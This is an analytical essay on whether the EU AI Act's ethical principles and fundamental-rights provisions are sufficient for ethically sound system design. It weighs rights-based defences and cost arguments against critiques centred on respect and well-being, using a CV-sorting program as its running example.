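# Are the EU AI Act's Ethical Principles Enough for Ethically Sound System Design?

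## What the AI Act says about ethics and what it requires of designers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and a second EU law amended it in July 2026. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets design requirements for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. It also applies to companies outside Europe if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people in the EU use their systems' output. Regulators around the world have mostly responded to the risks of AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules instead.

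The Act's preamble still lists seven ethical principles, and commentators often describe the whole law as resting on values such as fairness, justice, accountability and safety. But a system could be fair, safe and accountable and still treat people badly. Suppose a company sells a program that sorts job applications. The program makes no more mistakes about women than about men, keeps a record of what it does, and lets a recruiter overrule it. It may still put applicants through hours of tests that no employer reads, or reject them in a humiliating way.

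The list of four values comes from a paper by computer scientists and design researchers, not from the Act. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) says that critics of AI systems often apply principles "such as fairness, justice, accountability, and safety", and that laws such as the AI Act reflect this. It uses the four words as shorthand for a style of thinking about AI. It asks whether such principles are enough, since a system that is in some sense fair, just or safe can still exploit or coerce people, and it proposes adding respect. When the paper was presented in August 2022, the AI Act was still a draft from the European Commission (the EU's executive) and had no article of general principles. The final law has a longer list with a different legal standing.

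### How the seven principles got into the Act

The list dates from 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of independent experts appointed by the Commission, published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. They base this on four ethical principles, which the experts ground in fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it decided as it did). The guidelines then turn these principles into seven "key requirements" that developers can work on. The AI Act includes the seven requirements but not the four principles.

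In June 2023 the European Parliament tried to put the experts' principles into the law itself. Its amendments (European Parliament, 2024) contained a new Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems". Everyone covered by the regulation would have had to make their "best efforts" to develop and use AI in line with six of the experts' seven principles, leaving out accountability.

The article's second paragraph greatly weakened what looks like a general ethical duty for the whole industry. Companies with high-risk systems would have complied with the principles by meeting the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the related obligations, which they had to meet anyway. For all AI systems, companies could have applied the principles through other articles, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". The third paragraph probably mattered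 more. Under it, the European bodies that write technical standards for high-risk systems would have had to treat the principles as "outcome-based objectives", which would have given the principles a formal place in the documents that engineers follow.

Article 4a did not survive the negotiations between Parliament, the member states and the Commission. By February 2024, in the compromise text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed, the principles had moved to the preamble. They are now in *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act. The six definitions came across almost word for word, except that "shall be developed and used" became "are developed and used". Accountability came back as the seventh. In shortened form, the principles are these:

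- Human agency and oversight: AI is a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and stays under appropriate human control.
- Technical robustness and safety: systems hold up when problems occur, resist tampering, and cause as little unintended harm as possible.
- Privacy and data governance: developers and users follow data protection rules and work with data of high quality.
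- Transparency: people can trace and explain what a system does, they know when they are dealing with one, and those it affects know their rights.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: development includes diverse actors and promotes equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, while avoiding discrimination and unfair bias that the law prohibits.
- Societal and environmental well-being: AI is sustainable and benefits all human beings, and someone monitors its long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy.
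- Accountability: the recital names it and gives no definition. (In the 2019 guidelines it covers auditing, the reporting of harms, and redress for the people who suffer them.)

Three of the four words in the popular description are on the list. Fairness shares an entry with diversity and non-discrimination, safety shares one with robustness, and accountability has its own. Justice is not on the list, and the Act's catalogue of high-risk uses mentions it only in the sense of the administration of justice by courts. Fairness arguably covers some of the same ground, but under its definition the biases to avoid are those "prohibited by Union or national law", so a designer who wants to know which biases are wrong mostly has to look to discrimination law. Human dignity and personal autonomy appear in the definition of human agency and oversight, although neither has its own heading.

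Moving the list from an article to a recital changed its legal effect. An EU regulation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislature gives its reasons, followed by articles, which create the duties. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments, explains that recitals do not bind on their own, but that authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. No authority can fine a company merely for ignoring Recital 27, but a court can use it to help decide what an unclear term in an article means.

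The recital's wording is soft even for a recital. Developers should translate the principles into the design of AI models "when possible", and companies, universities and standards bodies should take them into account "as appropriate" when they develop voluntary best practices and standards. The firmest sentence makes the principles the basis for codes of conduct, which are also voluntary. Under *Recital 7*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, the common binding rules for high-risk systems should also take the 2019 guidelines into account. This supports reading the articles as an attempt to put at least part of the experts' list into law.

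### What the articles require

Article 1 sets out the purposes of the Act. In the amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and the second is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Act is meant to do this while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. The word "ethical" does not appear in the article. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which opens with human dignity, and most ethical concerns enter the binding text mainly through them.

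Most duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider is the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally. With the CV-sorting program, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act doesn't cover military systems or systems that exist only for scientific research, and it places no obligations on people for their private use of AI.

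How much the law requires depends on risk, which Article 3 defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels of risk.

The Act prohibits nine practices, which make up its highest risk tier. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and harmful manipulation of people or exploitation of their vulnerabilities. The newest prohibition covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse.

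The next class is high-risk systems. A system can fall into this class because of its use in a field listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, employment, credit, policing, migration or the courts. CV-sorting software is one of the Commission's own examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I. A provider in an Annex III field can still conclude, under certain conditions, that its system poses no significant risk, but it must then document that assessment and register the system.

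Articles 8 to 15 contain the design requirements for high-risk systems. For the maker of a CV-sorting program they come down to the following:

- Article 8: meet all the requirements below, in a way that fits the system's purpose and the state of the art.
- Article 9: look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and design them out as far as is technically feasible.
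- Article 10: use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check it for harmful or discriminatory bias.
- Article 11: write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.
- Article 12: build in automatic logs, so that others can trace what the system did.
- Article 13: give the employer clear instructions, and make the output clear enough to interpret.
- Article 14: build the system so that a human being can effectively oversee it.
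- Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Of these eight, Article 9 leaves the most room for ethical thinking, because "fundamental rights" is a wide category and the provider must look for risks to them. But according to *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider only has to deal with risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider initially makes that judgment. Technical standards, and for some deployers an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, are meant to constrain such judgments.

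The seven principles only partly match the eight articles. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act covers human oversight, which it ties to preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 15 covers robustness, Article 13 covers transparency, and the records under Articles 11 and 12 support accountability. Fairness is covered less fully. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. It has no equivalent to the part of the fairness principle about including diverse actors and promoting cultural diversity. None of the eight articles is specifically about societal and environmental well-being.

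Below the high-risk class, the Act requires much less. Under Article 50, providers must make clear that chatbots are machines and mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These transparency duties depend on a system's function, so they can also apply to high-risk systems. The Act sets no design requirements for the lowest class, systems with minimal or no risk.

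*Article 95* of the EU AI Act covers voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk class. The Commission's AI Office and the member states are to encourage companies to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to these systems voluntarily. A code may also draw on the 2019 ethics guidelines, environmental sustainability and inclusive design. *Recital 165*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, explains that this may lead to a larger uptake of ethical and trustworthy AI. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited or no risk, so for most systems the Act promotes the seven principles only through encouragement, if at all.

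### Which duties apply now

Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that lawyers call the AI Omnibus, changed that. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date. The legislature gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies meant to check their compliance.

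The postponement covers the high-risk rules. It did not change the existing prohibitions or the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) stresses. General-purpose models are the large models, such as those behind chatbots, on which other companies build their own systems. Their providers' duties began to apply in August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 also kept their original date, according to White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The only exception was the duty to mark synthetic content, for which systems already on the market had four extra months, until 2 December 2026.

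| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The first eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
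| High-risk requirements for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, therefore, no provider yet has to meet Articles 8 to 15, and some never will have to for their current products. The high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amending law, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its CV-sorting program in November 2027, it can keep selling that program without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

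The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's requirements. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently; now they have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission is to write corresponding requirements into the separate law on machines. A new Article 4a, unrelated to the one Parliament proposed in 2023, allows providers and deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias. For systems outside the high-risk class, the article permits this but creates no duty to look for bias.

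### Three senses of "sufficient"

People who disagree about whether the Act's principles are sufficient are often answering different questions, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

The coverage question is whether the seven principles name all the values that good design needs. People who think respect or social justice is missing would say no. Others might dispute this by arguing that the definition of human agency and oversight already includes human dignity.

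The guidance question is whether the principles tell a designer which option to choose. Suppose the maker of the CV-sorting program must choose between a model simple enough for a recruiter to follow and challenge, and one that makes fewer mistakes but whose rankings nobody can explain. Transparency and human oversight favour the simple model, robustness favours the accurate one, and fairness could favour either, depending on who suffers from the extra mistakes. Recital 27 does not rank the principles. Article 9 calls for the provider to strike "an appropriate balance" in meeting the requirements but does not specify where that balance lies. Adding an eighth principle might improve coverage, but it would not obviously improve guidance and may well worsen it, since any new principle can conflict with the existing seven.

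The effect question is whether adopting the principles changes the systems that companies build. A complete and precise list could still make no difference if nobody on the development team reads it or if following it costs more than ignoring it. For much of the Act, the evidence needed to answer this question cannot exist yet. The first prohibitions have applied for almost two years and most of the transparency duties for four months, so researchers can look for their effects. For Articles 8 to 15, any answer given before December 2027 is a forecast or an inference from what companies did under earlier, voluntary guidelines.

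## The view that the principles and fundamental rights are enough for a law

A person can think that the AI Act names enough values without thinking that every system that complies with it is good, just as a highway code can be a good law even if many of the drivers who obey it are rude. Most arguments that the Act's values are sufficient concern how much a law should demand, and they leave designers free to aim higher. The law professor Georgios Pavlidis defends the Act directly. Other arguments come from people who wrote before the Act existed, and one comes from a critic who thinks it demands too much.

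### Reading the principles together with the Charter

The popular four-word summary of the Act's values leaves out the dignity, autonomy and societal well-being that Recital 27 mentions. The 2019 guidelines behind the recital contain still more. According to Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung in *The European Union’s AI Act*, the guidelines' fairness requirement includes accessibility and stakeholder participation, and their accountability requirement covers trade-offs. Yeung was a member of the expert group that wrote the guidelines, and Smuha coordinated it.

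Defenders also cite the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which, unlike the recital, is binding. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues that because Article 1 of the Act names the protection of Charter rights as an aim, authorities and courts have to read all the later articles in the light of those rights. Pavlidis also finds that rights have specific legal functions in the Act. A significant risk to them helps decide whether a system counts as high-risk, and they are part of the risk duties in Article 9. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as injuries and damage to infrastructure. If a CV-sorting program unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, that would fall in the same legal category as an AI system injuring someone.

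The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law, but it mostly does not bind companies directly. The AI Act partly makes up for this by giving companies duties that refer to Charter rights.

The defenders have a good answer to anyone who says that the law omits dignity or autonomy, because the words are there and a judge can use them. It is much less clear how they help an applicant who spends hours on tests that no employer reads. For "human dignity" to lead to a better hiring program, someone has to show that pointless tests violate dignity and are not just inconsiderate, and a court might well disagree. The Charter argument therefore supports the claim that the law has a broad enough set of values, but it doesn't show that a system built under that law will treat people well.

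### A floor for people who disagree

Another argument is that people disagree about what a good life is. One person may find comfort in a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, while another thinks it a degrading substitute for real company. A law that required AI systems to help people flourish would have to decide which of them is right. A pluralist would prefer the law to prohibit only what nobody should have to put up with and leave the rest to choice.

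Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, tie this idea to human rights. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about what ethical conduct requires in a given case, but they want an agreed minimum standard that all conduct must meet to count as ethically acceptable. That minimum is meant partly to preserve a political order in which each person can pursue their own version of the good life.

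In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2018) distinguishes hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning people use when they make, shape or challenge the law. It can lead them to conclude that someone ought to do what the law forbids. Floridi's example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. In soft ethics, people consider the same moral questions but take the existing law as given, and work out what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with it. The recommendations of soft ethics are therefore always legal, and Floridi also calls it "post-compliance ethics".

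Floridi compares the law to the rules of a game, which determine which moves are legal but not how to play well. The law may allow the CV-sorting company to send rejected applicants either a considerate letter or a curt one, and soft ethics is about which to send. Floridi thinks organisations need soft ethics when the law has no straightforward answer, when they have to balance competing values, and when they could do more than the law requires. Soft ethics is "post-compliance" in logical order, but Floridi wants ethics to inform a project from the beginning, when changing course is easier and cheaper.

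Floridi's account of soft ethics is probably the clearest statement of why a law can be right to leave things out. He writes that even in the EU, legislation "does not cover everything (nor should it)". But he is equally clear that, for systems, compliance is "necessary but insufficient". Anyone who cites soft ethics to defend the Act's short list of values therefore has to accept that designers should do more than the Act requires.

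Floridi also says that soft ethics is appropriate only where the law is already morally good, and that it would be a mistake to rely on it in countries that disregard human rights, such as China, North Korea and Russia. In Floridi's view, EU law meets this condition because it normally respects human rights. The distinction between hard and soft ethics therefore can't show that the AI Act is good enough, because it presupposes that the law in question is broadly good. Someone who thinks that the Act is unjust, or that its minimum requirements are too low, is doing hard ethics, and Floridi accepts that hard ethics may still be needed inside the EU.

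The pluralist case for leaving matters to choice is strong for products that people pick for themselves but weak for systems that someone else uses on them. With the companion chatbot, the user more or less makes the choices. With the CV-sorting program, the software company and the employer make them, and the applicant has to accept the result or give up on the job. Respect for different ideas of the good life is not much of a reason to let an employer decide how applicants are treated. Many of the Act's high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing, migration and the courts, involve systems that the people affected do not choose.

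Floridi argues that companies have reasons to use their freedom well. Ethical thinking can help them find uses of technology that the public will welcome and avoid costly mistakes such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of Facebook users. (Google funded the research project to which the article belongs; Floridi declares no conflicts of interest.) Yeung and colleagues think it naive to expect much from voluntary standards in a global market that rewards being first. They accept that self-regulation has worked in a handful of industries whose members share a common fate, such as American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident, when another accident at one plant could have damaged them all. Hiring software seems different, because rejected applicants are not the software company's customers and treating them badly may do its business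 little harm.

The word "floor" is also slightly misleading for the AI Act. A company may always do more than the Act requires, but a national parliament often may not demand more. Smuha and Yeung point out that the Act aims at maximum harmonisation, so member states in principle cannot fill its gaps with their own legislation. A country that wanted stricter design rules for credit-scoring systems would probably have to persuade the rest of the EU first. This restriction is awkward for an argument that began with respect for disagreement.

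### Rights come with courts and case law

The Act's defenders can also argue that relying on ethics codes instead of rights would be worse. In 2019, when many companies were publishing such codes, Yeung and colleagues called AI ethics an "empty vessel" that anyone could fill with the content they preferred. Codes listed values such as transparency and fairness, with no agreement on what these required and no body to enforce them.

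They argue that human rights do better for several reasons. Rights rest on a shared commitment to the equal dignity of every person, which many governments accepted after the Second World War. They are part of the constitutions of democratic states, so they have an authority that a company's code lacks. People who believe someone has violated their rights can complain, and in many countries can go to court. Decades of judgments show, case by case, what the rights require.

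Rights law also has a method for handling conflicts between values. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, protects freedom of expression but allows states to restrict it for listed purposes, such as protecting the reputation of others. Any restriction must have a basis in law, be necessary in a democratic society, and be proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than its purpose requires.

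Designers can apply the same reasoning. Suppose an employer asks the maker of the CV-sorting program to film all applicants while they take an online test, to stop cheating. From a list of principles, the designers learn that privacy and fairness both matter. In a rights analysis, they have to ask whether the law allows the filming, what legitimate purpose it serves, and whether something less intrusive would serve that purpose equally well. If the employer could get the same result by retesting the few finalists in person, filming everyone would be hard to justify. Yeung and colleagues say that developers following the 2019 EU guidelines had to reason about such trade-offs and document them, but got no substantive guidance on how to do it.

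Their proposal, which they call human rights-centred design, deliberation and oversight, would have the force of law. Developers of systems that pose a high risk to human rights would have to consult the people affected while the design could still change, and test the system against human rights standards throughout its life. If the threat to rights was disproportionate, they would have to redesign the system or not build it in that form. They would also have to keep records and prove that the system complied to an independent regulator with powers to investigate and punish. The proposal is modelled on the "safety case" in offshore oil drilling, where a company has to convince the regulator that it has found the major hazards and can control them.

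This may be the best argument that the principles and fundamental rights are enough for a law. It explains why a legislature should build on dignity and non-discrimination as rights before adding further ethical ideals that no court has interpreted. It also partly answers the guidance question, because designers can use proportionality to work out what to ask when values conflict.

The answer is only partial because a rights test mainly removes options. In the earlier choice between the simple hiring model and the more accurate one, the test excludes both if they discriminate unlawfully, but if both pass, the designer still has to choose and may get little more help from the case law. Rights can also be hard for developers to work with. Smuha and Yeung report that when the EU's expert group piloted the checklist that went with its guidelines, most respondents were mystified by the request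 to consider their system's impact on fundamental rights.

Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that human rights do not cover all the values that matter. They expect that engineers could turn privacy, non-discrimination and some rights to a fair procedure into software requirements fairly readily, but that doing the same for freedom of expression and freedom of conscience would be "fiendishly difficult". Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that ethics and human rights complement each other and that neither can replace the other. *Human-centricity in AI governance*, an article on what policymakers mean by "human-centred" AI, concludes that fundamental rights are necessary but not sufficient if the aim is technology that frees people and promotes their well-being. A system can therefore respect everyone's rights and still be poorly designed, though this is not an argument against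 rights as a legal standard.

The AI Act also differs from the regime that Yeung and colleagues proposed, so its defenders have to be careful with this argument. The Act shares some features with the proposal, such as record-keeping and risk management, but leaves many of the crucial judgments to providers. Yeung, writing with Smuha after the final text was agreed, doubts that this will protect rights effectively and expects the Act's principles to "remain primarily aspirational". The 2019 argument supports using rights as the standard much more than it supports the Act's way of enforcing them.

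### What additional values would cost

The remaining argument is practical. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has long argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In a September post, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says that the AI Omnibus did not fix this, that its changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU mainly gained time.

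Raposo's complaint about the Act's existing requirements also applies to proposals for new ones. If respect became a legal requirement for high-risk systems, companies would have to find out what it meant, document how they had met it, and pay lawyers to check. A vague value is especially troublesome when companies can be fined. The maker of the CV-sorting program can measure whether it rejects women more often than men, but can't easily predict whether an authority will find its rejection letters respectful enough. Small companies would probably suffer most, since large ones can more easily afford lawyers and consultants.

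Other writers share part of this diagnosis. In 2024 the technology industry association CCIA summarised a study by the legal scholar Martin Ebers in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes*. According to the summary, Ebers warns of legal uncertainty, overregulation and unjustified compliance costs. CCIA has an obvious interest in lighter rules, and its summary gives a one-sided impression. Ebers's article *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* finds overregulation in some areas and underregulation in others, and argues that the EU can correct both when it implements the Act.

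Raposo also criticised the Act from two sides while it was still a draft. The University of Oslo's summary of Raposo's talk (2022) listed requirements that would be difficult to meet and a possible setback for innovation, as well as a failure to properly safeguard the rights of people affected by AI. These criticisms are compatible, because a law can burden companies with requirements and still protect people poorly.

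That weakens the argument that, because the Act costs too much, it should contain no further values. Much of the cost comes from procedures such as documentation, logging and assessment, and the number of values only partly determines how much of this work the Act requires. A narrow ban on a particular way of exploiting people might protect them without requiring new documentation for every system. Lawmakers can also ease procedures and add protections at the same time, as they did in the AI Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties and banned non-consensual sexual imagery.

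The EU's wider politics on regulation are similarly mixed. Scott (2026), in *The EU’s Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore*, describes a speech in which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that twelve simplification packages, covering much more than AI, were saving around €17 billion a year in administrative burden. Minutes later, she announced a new law to protect children online. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds simplification too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

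The cost argument is entirely about the law. At most, it supports the reasonable conclusion that the EU should be slow to add legal duties, particularly vague ones. It gives no reason to think that systems built under a shorter list are ethically sound. There is also little hard evidence so far of how large the costs are, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

### Can a product-safety law protect rights?

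All these arguments assume that the Act can protect the rights it refers to. The main legal objection is that the Act uses the wrong kind of law to protect them. Much of the Act follows the model of EU product safety law, which also governs toys and machines. Under that model, a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, reduces them, and sells the product once the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 applies much the same procedure to fundamental rights.

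This works reasonably well for a toy with small parts. Engineers can measure the parts, and few people think a toy must be perfectly safe. Rights are different, because each person has a claim of their own. Suppose a hiring program treats 99 applicants out of 100 lawfully and rejects one because of her ethnicity. A rate of one in a hundred might be tolerable for a minor product fault, but she can still say the company discriminated against her, however it treated the other 99. Smuha and Yeung argue that people can observe and measure the dangers of chemicals or machinery, whereas fundamental rights are in effect "political constructs", and whether someone has infringed one depends on the right and the situation. They seriously doubt that anyone could turn rights into general standards with precise numbers.

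Product rules and rights also differ in timing. An article on the IACL-AIDC Blog, which covers constitutional law, explains that product rules settle in advance what a manufacturer must do, usually with parameters that are easy to quantify. The content of a right, such as privacy or non-discrimination, emerges later, as courts hear individual cases. This is awkward for the defenders, who praise rights for their case law. Courts rule on a new kind of system only after someone has built it and someone else has complained, so a designer who needs to decide this month has to guess from older cases.

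Almada and Petit (2025) give the best-known version of the objection in *The EU AI Act*. They describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights, two traditions of EU law with different structures, and argue that the combination can fail if it ignores those differences. They attribute part of the problem to legal institutions' tendency to continue as they began, which means that bodies with long experience of products may keep treating AI as one more product. In another version of the article, they compare the Act to a medley, which is meant to combine the best of two repertoires but may deliver too little of both. They propose adjusting the hybrid and do not conclude that the EU should abandon it.

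Defenders have two main replies. The first is that EU market law has changed. The AI Act rests on Article 114 of the TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of its internal market. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, the legal scholar Marušić argues that the EU now uses this power to build a regulated market with public aims, especially the protection of fundamental rights. On this reading, there is nothing odd about protecting rights through market rules. Pavlidis's account of the Act supports this, since several of its tools go beyond ordinary product law. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can demand a provider's documentation and ask for technical tests if the documentation is insufficient. Market authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system that endangers rights, and Pavlidis notes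 that the Act provides for action even against systems that comply with it but still cause harm.

The other reply is that rights and risk are less different than the objection implies. Most rights are not absolute, and courts regularly accept proportionate interference with them. Yeung and colleagues themselves describe proportionality as the human rights equivalent of the safety rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, similarly explains the Act's advance controls through the principles of precaution and proportionality. A court could read "acceptable" risk in Article 9 as proportionate risk in this sense. To call a risk to privacy acceptable, a provider would then have to show that the system served a legitimate purpose and that a less intrusive design would not achieve it. It would not be enough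 to show that the risk was small or expensive to remove.

That reading seems workable for privacy, where courts already weigh competing interests. It is harder to apply to dignity, which is inviolable under the Charter, and to direct discrimination, where the law allows few justifications. Whether it works also depends on who weighs the interests. In human rights law, a court or another independent body makes the final decision, and in the 2019 proposal a regulator would examine the developer's case. Under the AI Act, most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III can make the judgment themselves before selling the system, and an authority usually reviews it only if it has reason to suspect a problem.

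In *The Evolution of the Draft European Union AI Act*, the technology lawyer Fessenko (2023) expected Parliament's failed article on general principles to shift compliance away from following procedures and towards a system's actual effects. This was perhaps optimistic, because the article would have added little for high-risk providers. Under the final Act, protecting rights before a system goes on sale still depends heavily on how well its provider understands them.

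## The view that the principles leave out respect and well-being

A provider could understand every right in the Charter and still build a system that people find demeaning. Seymour and colleagues think the usual principles allow this because they mostly concern who gets what, and much less how a system should treat the people who use it or whom it judges. They call the missing value respect. Other design researchers think the aim should be well-being, meaning that a good system leaves people better off. Both groups would say the principles don't cover everything they should, but they would sometimes build different systems.

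The respect paper mentions the AI Act, then still a draft, only in passing, so it cannot show that the Act leaves out respect. But it does explain in some detail what a designer would have to do to show respect, which makes a comparison with the Act possible.

### Fairness between groups and respect for a person

Computer scientists usually test a hiring program for fairness by comparing groups, for example by checking whether it wrongly rejects women more often than men. A program can pass such a test and still treat everyone appallingly. Seymour and colleagues point to *A Mulching Proposal*, a satirical paper by Keyes and others about an algorithm that selects old people to be turned into food. Even if the fictional developers removed all bias from the selection, the system would be just as monstrous.

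This reflects an old division in moral philosophy between consequentialists, who judge an action by its results, and deontologists, who hold that some ways of treating people are wrong whatever the results. Seymour and colleagues place most statistical fairness on the consequentialist side, because it aims for the best balance of benefits or errors between groups. Respect for persons is traditionally a deontological idea. The maker of the CV-sorting program would assess fairness by asking whether it rejects similar shares of men and women, and respect by asking whether it is acceptable for the program to screen this applicant at all.

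Respect is easy to distinguish from statistical measures of fairness, but harder to distinguish from fairness in the everyday sense. Anyone can demand a fair hearing, for instance, without comparing groups, and a footnote in the paper mentions a deontological approach to fairness. Part of what the paper calls respect might therefore fit under a broader idea of fairness. Other parts, such as the tone in which a machine addresses someone, have little to do with fairness in any sense.

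### What each kind of respect asks of a designer

Robin Dillon's entry *Respect* (2003) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an influential distinction between appraisal respect and recognition respect. Appraisal respect means thinking highly of someone's character or conduct, and people can lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to act, and on the modern view everyone can claim it simply for being a person. Recognition respect is the kind that matters here, because a hiring program has to rate people, and even the applicants it ranks last are owed that respect.

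Immanuel Kant answered that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Dillon stresses the word "merely", since nobody can live without using other people's work. Seymour and colleagues conclude that a system fails Kant's test if its main purpose is to harvest personal data, because it then treats its users only as a source of value. The test also rules out "dark patterns", interface tricks that push people into particular choices, and protects a user who explicitly rejects the system's advice, even if the user is wrong. If the company were secretly using the answers from the applicant's hours of unread tests to train its next product, it would clearly be treating the applicant merely as a means.

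Critics of Kant complained that he respects only the capacity to reason that all people share, and neglects how people differ and how much they depend on each other. In 1992 Dillon proposed care respect, which means attending to a particular person's needs and circumstances and helping them flourish. A designer applying this idea would want to know how a timed typing test works for an applicant whose hands shake.

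The philosopher Charles Mills objected that Kantian respect is usually understood in terms of an imagined person without a race. He wanted to revise the theory to address openly the habits of disrespect that racism has left behind. For designers, this means that treating everyone identically may not respect everyone equally, because some groups have long received less respect than others. One of the paper's examples is machine vision that fails to recognise people with dark skin as people, whether in a webcam meant to follow faces or a self-driving car meant to avoid pedestrians.

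According to the sociologist Erving Goffman, people show regard for each other through a kind of performance. He called the small rituals by which we acknowledge someone's position "deference". People of any rank can be owed deference. In a hospital, for example, doctors, nurses and specialists should all defer to each other's expertise. A diagnostic program that corrects a nurse in front of a patient may be accurate but still fail to show deference.

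Another idea in the paper is ascribed agency, which means giving people room to act skilfully for themselves. Offering an older passenger a seat is considerate, but it may imply that they are too weak to stand. Software can be similarly patronising, for instance if it forces experienced users through a tutorial. If it labels larger fonts "for the visually impaired", people who would like bigger letters but don't think of themselves as impaired may avoid them.

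Dillon's entry mainly treats respect as an attitude, which gives some reason to doubt that a machine can respect anybody. In its example, a teenager who disdains adults but is polite to a friend's parents in order to get the car is manipulating them, not respecting them. But the entry also allows that laws and institutions can express respect or, like slavery, disrespect, and software seems able to do the same. *Respectful Things* (Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes having respect from showing it, and argues that a smart home device only needs to show it. That is enough for most purposes, because people at a company decide how its product behaves. However, a company can also program good manners in order to sell more, much as the teenager is polite to get the car.

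### Suggested replies, insults and photo labels

Gmail can suggest ready-made text for an email, so that the user has less to write. Seymour and colleagues find both respect and disrespect in this small feature:

- It saves the user's time by doing the predictable part of the work, which is a form of deference.
- It offers a few canned choices, which leave the user less room to compose a reply of their own (ascribed agency).
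- It helps the user to answer quickly and seem attentive to the other person, although the authors doubt that this succeeds.
- It presents answering as a burden, when it could be a response to an actual person (care respect).
- It tries to match the user's style and perhaps the norms of an institution, and sometimes gets them wrong.

A bias test would probably miss all five points. The analysis does not settle whether Google should offer the feature, and the harm is modest. It is more useful for design details, and might lead a designer to show suggestions only when the user asks for them.

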